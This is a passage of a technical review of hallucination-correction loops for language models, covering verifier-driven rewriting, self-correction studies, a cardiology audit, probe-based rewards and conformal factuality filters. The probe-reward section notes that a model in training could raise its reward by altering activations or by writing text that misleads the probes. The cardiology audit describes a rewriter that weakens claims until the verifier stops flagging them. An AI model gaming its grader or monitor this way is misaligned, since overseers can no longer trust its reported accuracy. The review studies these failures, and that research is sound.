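1. The generator drafts an answer.
2. The system splits the draft into claims and gathers evidence for each.
3. The verifier judges every claim.
4. If the verifier flags nothing, the system shows the answer and stops.
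5. Otherwise, the system changes the flagged claims and returns to step 2 with the new text.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the system stops even if some flags remain.

The loop needs the limit in step 6 because no rewrite may ever satisfy a verifier that is wrong. Suppose the verifier has flagged the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. The system has six main options in step 5:

| Action | Result | Main drawback |
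|---|---|---|
| Delete | The sentence disappears | Anything true in the sentence goes too |
| Weaken | "It opened in the late nineteenth century" | The answer becomes vaguer |
| Correct from evidence | "It opened in 1889" | The system needs a source, which may be wrong |
| Retract openly | "It opened in 1899. Actually, that date may be wrong." | The reader sees the error and gets no replacement |
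| Regenerate | The model writes a new answer | The new answer may contain new errors |
| Abstain | "I can't answer that reliably" | The reader loses the correct claims as well |

The right action depends partly on why the claim was flagged. Evidence that contradicts a claim often supplies the correction, which is missing when the evidence doesn't mention the claim. Song and colleagues found that searches leave far more claims unsettled than they contradict, so a revision loop that acts on every unsupported claim changes far more text than one that acts only on contradictions. A model can also abstain on just part of a question. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that if a document gives a location but no date, answering with the location alone tells the reader more than refusing the whole question.

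### Revising from evidence

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that searches for evidence about a model's finished answer, then edits the answer to agree with that evidence. PaLM, a Google language model, first writes questions covering each point in the text. A search engine returns five web pages per question, and a ranking model keeps the most relevant excerpt. PaLM checks whether the text and the excerpt imply the same answer to the question. If they disagree, PaLM edits the text, and the system rejects edits that change too much.

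The neutral questions help avoid confirmation bias. When the researchers searched for "California actually produces the most peaches", they found an article repeating the claim. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article naming South Carolina.

Gao and colleagues measured two things. Attribution is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. Preservation is:

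preservation = intent × max(1 − edits/length, 0)

Here intent is 1 if human annotators judge that the revision completely keeps the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Edits are single-character changes, and length is the number of characters in the original. Correcting "It opened in 1899." to "It opened in 1889." changes one character of 18, so preservation is 0.94. Measuring preservation is necessary because an editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the whole answer with a page from the search.

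On PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised attribution from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the original intent 90.0% of the time. EFEC, an older trained editor, reached 48.3% attribution with the same evidence but kept the intent only 16.0% of the time, often because it cut a passage down to one sentence. Both fell well short of manual editing. The researchers edited 30 answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, and preservation was still 88%.

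One reason so many sentences remained unsupported is that RARR edits a claim only when it finds evidence that disagrees with it. It tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, including invented ones. It can also introduce errors. One answer correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but RARR found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a rerun channel, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand, which no longer followed.

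### Checking without evidence

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested a method that relies only on the model's memory. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and revises the draft. In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model correctly answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list.

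The separation matters because a model tends to repeat its draft's mistakes when the draft is in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave Llama 65B 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Without checking, 17% of the names were right. This rose to 29% when the model wrote and answered checking questions in one pass with the draft in its context, and to 36% when it answered them without the draft.

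Much of that gain came from deletion. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On questions with several short answers, the method did more than delete, since recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gave) rose from 0.38 to 0.46. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50.

Asking the model a direct question about a flagged claim works when the model can recall the fact that way but gets it wrong in a longer answer. It can't help when the model doesn't have the fact. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that self-verification without external data may confirm wrong answers.

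### The dispute over self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. The tests included school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). These are the percentages of correct answers:

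| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of review | When researchers stop at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column uses the method of some earlier studies that reported success. They checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop once the model was right. Under this rule a correct answer can never change, so even random guessing would raise the score. Without the key, reviewing made the models less accurate. GPT-3.5 kept most of its mathematics answers, but when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than fixed a wrong one.

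Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in earlier comparisons. Some researchers gave the model clearer instructions for the review than for the first answer, so part of the gain came from the better instructions. Others did not account for the extra responses the model generated. In one test, copies of a model that debated each other reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

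A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work showing that models could correct themselves in general tasks when the feedback came only from prompting the same model. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on tasks exceptionally well suited to it. Listing names may be one such task, because the model can check each name with a simple question. The survey's conclusion was disputed at the time, and *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that models can correct themselves without external feedback.

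Most of this evidence concerns models from 2023. Developers have since trained reasoning models on a large scale to work through problems before answering, which meets one of the survey's conditions. Reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer, but the model needs outside evidence for facts it never learned. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer cardiology questions from memory, then gave it passages from the guidelines and had it judge 284 false claims from those answers. It rejected 234 (82%).

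That test was somewhat favourable, because a smaller verifier had already flagged all 284 claims. It also had no comparison without the passages, so the result doesn't show how much the evidence contributed. GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of 235 good claims that the smaller verifier had wrongly flagged, so even a strong model with evidence can cause a loop to revise claims that were already good.

### An audit of correction loops in cardiology

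Masimov and colleagues designed the cardiology study mainly to follow flagged claims through a complete loop of checking and revision. They prepared 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, including 100 about individual patients, and a practising internist reviewed all the questions. GPT-5.4 answered each one in six or seven sentences without any documents. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answers into claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five passages from them.

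GPT-4.1-mini labeled each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable, and gave one-sentence explanations. GPT-5.4 used these explanations to rewrite only the refuted claims, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

The first check marked 606 claims as refuted. The researchers examined all of them, and the internist confirmed those they judged false. Of the 606, 284 (47%) were fabrications, 235 were consistent with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

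Between 85.2% and 95.1% of the revision loops, depending on the retrieval method, ended with no claims that the verifier judged refuted. The figure was 96.2% to 98.8% when answers that needed no revision were included. But a loop can end this way because the claim is now right, because it has become too vague to refute, or because the verifier has missed an error.

Many of the 606 flags concerned the same claim in different runs. Grouping them left 160 distinct claims, including 59 fabrications and 75 good claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted:

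| Outcome | Fabrications | Good claims wrongly refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened into something easier to defend | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong because of the rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The loop corrected about two-thirds of the fabrications, but it turned 15 good claims into errors, one for every two or three fabrications it corrected. This happened because the rewriter was told to fix a problem that did not exist. It could comply by writing something false or by weakening the claim until the verifier no longer flagged it. The rewriter also weakened 11 of the 18 true claims whose support lay outside the guidelines. Weakening a claim is safer than adding an error, but it gives the reader less information.

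A better verifier would prevent some of this damage. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the original versions of the claims that rewriting damaged, and it would have left 45.5% of them unchanged.

### How many errors were left?

The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. Of these, 27 were good claims and 49 were real errors, 17 of which (35%) had been introduced by rewriting. The 49 errors were spread over 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the loop reduced hallucinated content by about an order of magnitude, but this compares 284 false claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end. The number of false claims fell from 284 to 49, a reduction of about sixfold.

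Even the count of 49 errors is too low, because it includes only those the verifier still flagged. The audit found 44 cases in which rewriting damaged a claim, but only 17 of the 49 errors came from rewriting. The verifier presumably passed most of the other damaged claims.

The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five to be wrong. All five were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold given as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would mean about 450 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims. The rewriter had instructions to leave accepted claims alone, so most of these errors probably reached the final answers. The estimate is rough and depends on one clinician's judgment, but even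 the low end of the interval, 95 errors, is almost twice the 49 that the verifier was still flagging.

### Deleting, copying or rewriting

The cardiology loop always rewrote refuted claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared rewriting with simpler actions on the same answers. The comparison started with 916 RAGTruth responses that a trained detector had flagged. RAGTruth's human annotators had found unsupported text in 740 of these and none in the other 176.

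A simple program split the responses into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one, and 3,014 claims fell below the threshold of 0.5. The researchers then tried three kinds of repair:

- **Removal** deletes every flagged claim.
- **Extractive repair** replaces the claim with the most similar passage from the source, or deletes it if the replacement fails a check.
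- **Generative repair** has a smaller Qwen model rewrite the claim. If the rewrite fails, the system tries extractive repair and then deletion.

The check rejects replacements that contain numbers, dates or names missing from the source, and runs the verifier again on the new text. In one case, a response said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the date. Removal lost both details, while the other two methods kept the prison term and dropped the date.

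Three language models then judged whether each repaired response still contained unsupported content. The percentages for Qwen and Gemma come partly from the differences that the paper reports, and the text kept under extractive repair comes from its figures for the two groups of responses:

| | Original | Removal | Extractive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
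| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Responses judged faulty by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| By Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| By Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Removal left the fewest faulty responses and the least text, while generative repair left the most of both. The difference between extractive and generative repair was too small to be reliable with Llama as the judge. Of the 3,014 flagged claims, generative repair rewrote 913, replaced 459 with source text and fell back on deleting the other 1,642.

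The sizes of the improvements are much less certain than their order. The judges often disagreed with one another (κ between 0.07 and 0.48) and with the human annotators. The annotators had found no unsupported text in 176 of the original responses, but Qwen passed 25.6% of these and Gemma 2.3%.

The human annotations provide a separate estimate of the effect of removing flagged claims. The researchers matched 6,921 of the claims to the annotated text, and 1,206 of those were unsupported. The verifier flagged 1,035 of the unsupported claims and 1,549 good ones. Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 17.4% to 3.9%, but it would also delete 27% of the good claims. The 171 remaining unsupported claims could affect at most 19% of the responses. Even allowing for some unsupported claims among those the researchers couldn't match, this is far below the judges'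 figures of 54% to 95%. The judges were therefore mostly flagging text that the annotators had accepted.

The pipeline changed 83.5% of the responses in which annotators had found nothing wrong. It removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of those. Some of the deleted text may have contained errors that the annotators missed, but the verifier's low precision (40%) suggests that much of it was sound.

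"Text kept" is also a poor measure of what a reader gets. In one restaurant description, extractive repair replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence calling the menu "scattered and overwhelming", and this counted as retained content. Nobody rated the repaired responses for usefulness or completeness, so the study can't show which method readers would prefer. The study also didn't test deleting the same number of claims at random. Some of the improvement may come from length alone, because shorter responses give a judge less to fault.

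### Correcting the answer as the model writes it

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes instead of documents and trained the generator to respond to them. Their generator was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, writing long factual answers. The loop works on one suspect passage at a time:

1. One probe locates spans of text that make checkable claims.
2. A second probe estimates whether each span is a fabrication. A score of at least 0.7 triggers a response.
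3. In a separate prompt, Gemma learns that a grader has flagged the span. It can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes a short continuation to match.
4. The system inserts the correction or retraction after the claim, and Gemma continues the answer from there.

An inserted passage typically begins with something like "actually, let me check that". The reader therefore sees the original error followed by the change.

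Before training, Gemma was poor at revising unsupported claims. Given 1.14 million of them, it maintained 39.5%. Only 14.7% of its graded attempts at correction fixed the error without adding another. Retractions succeeded more often, 69.4% of the time, because withdrawing a claim doesn't require knowing the right answer.

To improve on this, Prasad and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive a high reward more likely. Much of the reward came from two further probes, which estimated whether a correction had fixed the error or a retraction had withdrawn the right part. A language model also checked that the text was readable and specific. A good correction could receive up to 0.95 and a good retraction up to 0.65, so the model being trained got the most reward by correcting when it could and retracting otherwise.

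All four probes were trained to reproduce labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned with the help of web search. The probes cost about $3,800, whereas the researchers estimated that using Gemini itself as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees.

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text written by the model being trained. If they read the trained model's own activations, training could raise the reward by changing those activations without improving the text. With the frozen copy, only a change in the text can change the score, though the model might still learn to write text that misleads the probes. After training, the researchers could run the reward probes on the trained model's activations with almost identical results, which avoids keeping two models in memory.

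### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model produced. For this result, the system sampled 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, chose the most common action, and used the response with the highest probe score. Averaging the paper's three runs gives the following counts:

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, in points |
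|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma, with nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections and retractions inserted during writing | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the errors they resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

Each figure in the last column is a share of the original 17.5. The first 10 points come from the trained model making fewer errors in its ordinary writing, even though training rewarded only its responses to flags.

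The 35 points come from an indirect effect. Once an answer contains a correction or retraction, Gemma makes fewer errors in the text that follows, perhaps because the insertion prompts it to be more careful. It also makes about 7% fewer claims (59.1 instead of 63.6 per answer), but that change is too small to explain the drop.

The last 13 points are the direct effect. The probes caught 5.4 of the remaining 9.6 errors per answer. Gemma fixed 22% of those and properly retracted 36%, which removed about 3.1 errors. But the probes also flagged 0.9 good claims per answer. Counting each good claim that Gemma then changed as a new error leaves a net reduction of 2.2 errors per answer.

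After training, Gemma changed almost every claim that the probes had wrongly flagged, whereas the untrained model had kept 29% to 44% of them. The reward for keeping a claim was always zero, which explains the difference. Both here and in the cardiology loop, the rewriter had learned or been told to change whatever the verifier flagged, so the verifier's false positives damaged the text.

Using the same probes and insertions with the untrained Gemma reduces hallucinations by about 31%. The rest of the reported reduction comes from training and from choosing among 32 samples.

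The probes also evaluated Gemma's corrections better than Gemma did. Using the probes to choose among 256 responses from the untrained model resolved about 34% of detected errors, compared with 22% when Gemma scored the responses itself. Obeso and colleagues found the same advantage for probes in detecting fabrications in long answers.

The insertions caused a new problem in about 3% of answers. In one, Gemma was describing the real case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*. After one successful correction, it wrongly said it knew of no such case, then kept describing the case and retracting what it had written. The researchers found no overall preference between answers from the trained and original models, but they tested this without insertions, so it remains unknown whether readers like answers that repeatedly correct themselves.

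### Why a passing answer can still be wrong

A loop that continues until the verifier is satisfied will always look successful to that verifier. Its real success depends on whether the rewriter has the right information. Suppose a verifier flags 80% of false claims and 10% of good ones, and consider 100 rewrites of flagged claims:

| | Rewriter with good evidence | Rewriter that is guessing |
|---|---|---|
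| Correct rewrites | 90 | 10 |
| Correct rewrites that pass | 81 | 9 |
| False rewrites that pass | 2 | 18 |
| Share of passing rewrites that are false | 2% | 67% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both columns, but two-thirds of the rewrites it passes in the second column are false. Guessing produces many more false claims, so more of them get past the verifier.

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, found a similar gap when GPT-3.5 detected and revised false answers to questions without outside evidence. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that revision removed 72.5% of the hallucinations, but only 25.5% of the revisions were close to the reference answer. For summaries, where GPT-3.5 could read the source document, the two figures were 59.5% and 59.0%. The closeness measure compares wording, so it can reject a correct answer phrased differently or accept a long summary with one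 wrong detail. Even so, a model without the right information can easily replace a detectable error with something vague, evasive or less obviously wrong.

Passing also means only that the claim meets the verifier's standard. RARR's edit about MeTV was false but agreed with a web page, so it would have passed a final evaluation that used the same page.

For these reasons, the final test needs a different judge from the verifier and, where possible, different evidence. Giving the same model a new prompt is not enough. In the repair comparison, the measured improvement was largest when the judge was Qwen-2.5-32B, which had also served as the verifier. The share of responses judged faulty fell by 39 percentage points after removal with Qwen as the judge, and by 26 with Llama. A bias toward text Qwen had already approved would produce such a difference, but the difference alone doesn't prove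 that bias.

*Features as Rewards* has a similar weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes, the probes trained Gemma, and Gemini then graded the result with the same prompts and search tool. The evaluation therefore can't reveal mistakes that Gemini makes both times. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces the risk but isn't an independent measurement of the 58%.

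Human review of final answers is slower, but it can find errors the loop missed, as the internist's review of 100 claims did. Reviewers should include claims the verifier never flagged and record correct claims that the loop deleted, weakened or made false. Huang's review of these methods recommends measuring corrections and regressions separately. A loop that fixes 40 errors and creates 15 has the same net effect as one that fixes 25 and creates none, but only the first introduces errors into claims that were correct.

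## How strict should the check be, and do repeated checks help?

A verifier can wrongly flag a good claim, which may then be kept from the reader, or miss a fabrication, which the reader then sees unchanged. Changing the verifier's threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. The best threshold depends on how common fabrications are and how much harm each error does.

### One check on a thousand claims

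Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and a verifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. The verifier catches 40 false claims but also flags 95 of the 950 true ones, so its precision is about 30%. It passes 865 claims, 10 of them false, which reduces the share of false claims from 5% to 1.2%.

The same verifier looks very different when the share of false claims changes:

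| False claims per 1,000 | Caught | True claims flagged | Precision | False share of passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18.2% |

With 50 false claims in 1,000, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate. That ratio is 8 here, so the odds become 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. A pass multiplies the original odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. These factors stay the same as long as the verifier's error rates do, but the result also depends on the starting odds.

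### Choosing a threshold by cost

The verifier might produce the results below at other thresholds. The error totals count each wrongly flagged true claim as 1 and each missed false claim as 1, 10 or 100.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Cost, miss = 1 | Cost, miss = 10 | Cost, miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
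| Lenient | 52% | 2% | 24 | 19 | **43** | 259 | 2,419 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 | 105 | **195** | 1,095 |
| Strict | 94% | 30% | 3 | 285 | 288 | 315 | **585** |

The best option is different in each cost column. If a miss is no worse than a wrong flag, the middle setting does more harm than having no check. The best option also depends on the share of false claims. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false and a miss were weighted at 10, the strict setting would have the lowest total, at 360 compared with 480 for the middle one.

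The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the system does next. A warning that the reader can ignore does little harm, but a forced rewrite can turn a true claim into a false one, as it did in the cardiology loop.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify to Amplify* that when a model reasons in steps, the verifier's two kinds of error have inherently different consequences. If the verifier accepts a wrong step, the generator builds on it, but if it rejects a right step, the generator can usually try again. They analyse verifiers that may accept only a fixed number of wrong steps while they learn. In some of their examples, allowing one more wrong acceptance prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections. Requiring a verifier never to accept a wrong step can therefore make it reject many more right ones.

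### When a score is a probability

A verifier's scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 20% of the claims with a score of 0.2 are false. The best threshold then follows directly from the costs. Flag a claim if its probability of being false is greater than

cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If missing a fabricated claim is ten times as bad as flagging a true one, the system should flag any claim with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being fabricated. This includes some claims that are 90% likely to be true.

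A classifier can have a good AUROC and still give miscalibrated scores. For example, halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the probabilities wrong. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, warn that a model's raw confidence is often miscalibrated, especially after instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests.

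Scores can also lose their calibration when the share of false claims changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a verifier on data in which half the claims are false, and the verifier gives a claim a 50% probability of being false. If only 5% of claims are false in use, and nothing else has changed, the correct probability is 5%. Many training sets contain a far higher share of false claims than ordinary output does, so this correction can be large.

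### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a chosen error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to long answers. Their system deletes the least certain claims until what remains is likely to be entirely correct:

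1. Collect n questions like those the system will receive, and have the generator answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims and give every claim a confidence score, where higher means more likely to be true.
3. Have people label the claims, and note the highest score that any false claim received in each answer.
4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. For an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
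5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold, and join them into a text.

For example, suppose the highest-scoring false claims from each of nine answers score 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. After filtering, a new answer will contain a false claim only if that claim scored above 0.70.

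The reason this works is simple. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its own highest false score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions in the combined order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In general:

P(every claim kept is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled questions and the new one would not change their joint probability. Random draws from one fixed source satisfy this. The proof also requires at least 19 examples for an error rate of 5%. Nine would be too few, because the method would need the tenth score out of nine.

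The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even random scores, but a poor method has to delete more text to meet it. The best practical method that Mohri and Hashimoto tried compares each claim with five other answers to the same question and counts how many support it. A false claim that the model repeats every time gets a high score, which raises the threshold for every answer.

### How much text the guarantee costs

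Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves. About a quarter of the biographies were entirely correct before any claims were deleted. Raising this to about 80% required deleting roughly half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 points, from around 75%. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting about a tenth of the claims.

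The filtered texts are usually shorter and vaguer. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*. It removed every claim from an answer about a Colombian high jumper, and the system suggested a search engine instead. An empty answer counts as correct, so a system can satisfy the guarantee by returning no claims.

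The promise is also an average over questions. If three-quarters of questions are about famous people, a system could reach 90% by answering all of those correctly and only 60% of the rest. The average also covers the random choice of labelled examples, so one set can give a threshold that is too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each set of 50 questions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 questions.

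Several later methods address these weaknesses. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) lets the guaranteed level vary with the prompt, so the system can keep most claims and attach a lower probability to harder answers. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) provides guarantees for separate groups of claims, though it notes that a valid filter may still keep too few claims to be useful. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual, because deleting one step of reasoning can leave later steps without support.

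### When the data shift

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filters whose labelled examples no longer resembled the answers being filtered. They set thresholds for small open models using labelled claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of correct answers could then fall below the promised level, especially at strict settings, and the drop was largest for mathematics. Some entailment models met that level in one set of tests, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they behaved differently when the model generating the answers changed.

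In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled examples brought the results back to the target but left far more answers empty. Adding too few did not bring them back. To add the right proportion, a developer would have to know in advance how often the generator will fabricate, which is usually what the check is meant to measure.

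Larger scorers did not reliably perform better. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 preserved useful answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter version, and a small entailment model matched or beat language models prompted for a confidence score. Chen and colleagues report that it uses over 100 times less computation, but their estimates for a fixed amount of text imply about 30 times less than gpt-oss-20b.

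*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to repair the guarantee by giving more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this came closer to the guaranteed level than the standard method did. Choosing among a few fixed options is much simpler than filtering a long answer, so the result may not hold for long answers.

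### Stacking checks

A developer can also run a second check, and its effect depends on which claims it covers. If the second verifier rechecks only flagged claims and can clear them, precision rises but recall falls. GPT-5 played a similar role in the Lynx audit when it sorted Lynx's flags. If the second verifier rechecks the claims that passed, recall rises but so does the number of wrong flags. With two independent verifiers like the one above, the thousand claims give:

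| Rule | False claims caught (of 50) | True claims flagged (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flag only if both flag | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Flag if either flags | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |

The word "independent" is doing a lot of work here. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses cascades, in which a claim must pass every check, without assuming independence. Each false claim has its own probability a of getting past a verifier. Some claims are easy to catch and have a low a, while others fool nearly every verifier. The share of false claims left after k acceptances is the average of aᵏ over all false claims:

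mₖ = E[aᵏ]

If each check independently has a probability a = 0.2 of accepting any given false claim, a fraction 0.2ᵏ of false claims pass k checks, or 0.8% for three checks. If instead a tenth of false claims pass every check (a = 1) and the rest have a = 1/9, a single check still accepts 20% of false claims, so one round of testing cannot distinguish the two cases. But three checks then accept 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%, and further checks cannot bring the figure below 10%.

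The table applies both cases to the thousand claims, with each check also wrongly flagging 10% of the true claims that reach it:

| Checks | False claims left, independent | False claims left, shared blind spot | False share of passed claims, independent | False share of passed claims, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 0.26% | 0.72% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 0.06% | 0.73% |
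| 10 | almost 0 | 10.0% | almost 0 | 1.49% |

With the shared blind spot, the second check helps, but the third makes the result slightly worse. No verifier can catch half of the false claims that survive the first check, and after the second check that share is 90%. Later checks keep removing true claims while these false ones always pass, so the text that passes ten checks is less reliable than the text that passes one.

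A blind spot can limit repeated checks even if every error in it has some chance of being caught. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are wrong, a check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of answers accepted five times would be wrong, and 0.0006% of those accepted ten times. With the correlation, the model gives 4.7% and 1.8%.

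Two verdicts on each of a generator's own errors are enough to estimate this correlation:

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

For the shared blind spot above, that is (0.111 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.44. The errors must come from the generator being checked, because a verifier may catch other errors well and still miss that generator's. Measuring the blind spot itself is harder. With five verdicts per error, Han could barely distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time. All of these tests used simulated data, so they show that the estimates work if the model is right, but not that real verifiers fit the model.

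### Retrying until an answer passes

Some systems respond to a flag by asking the generator for a new answer until the verifier accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, point out that with unlimited attempts, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose that out of 100 drafts answering one question, 30 are right and the verifier accepts 27 of them. Another 10 contain an error it always misses, and 60 contain other errors, of which it accepts 6. Of the 43 drafts it accepts, 27 are right, so retrying raises accuracy from 30% to 63%. But retrying also favors errors the verifier tends to miss, and the one it always misses rises from 14% of all wrong drafts to 63% of the wrong drafts it accepts.

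The calculation is exact for a single question, but it can be badly misleading for a mixture. Take 100 questions that the generator always answers correctly and 100 about facts it never learned, where it invents a new answer each time. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Policy | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, then abstain | 90 | 10 | 10% |
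| Up to ten drafts, then abstain | 100 | 65 | 39% |
| Unlimited drafts | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The accepted first drafts are 90% accurate, but unlimited retries lower accuracy to 50%, the same as with no verifier. Each extra attempt at an unanswerable question gives another fabrication a chance to pass the check. For obscure facts, it is therefore safer to limit the number of attempts and then abstain.

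Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine tasks, from Sudoku to factual questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a verifier in the same family (related models from one developer), and most from a verifier in another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Verification helped most with logic and mathematics, and less with factual recall.

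### Do different model families make different mistakes?

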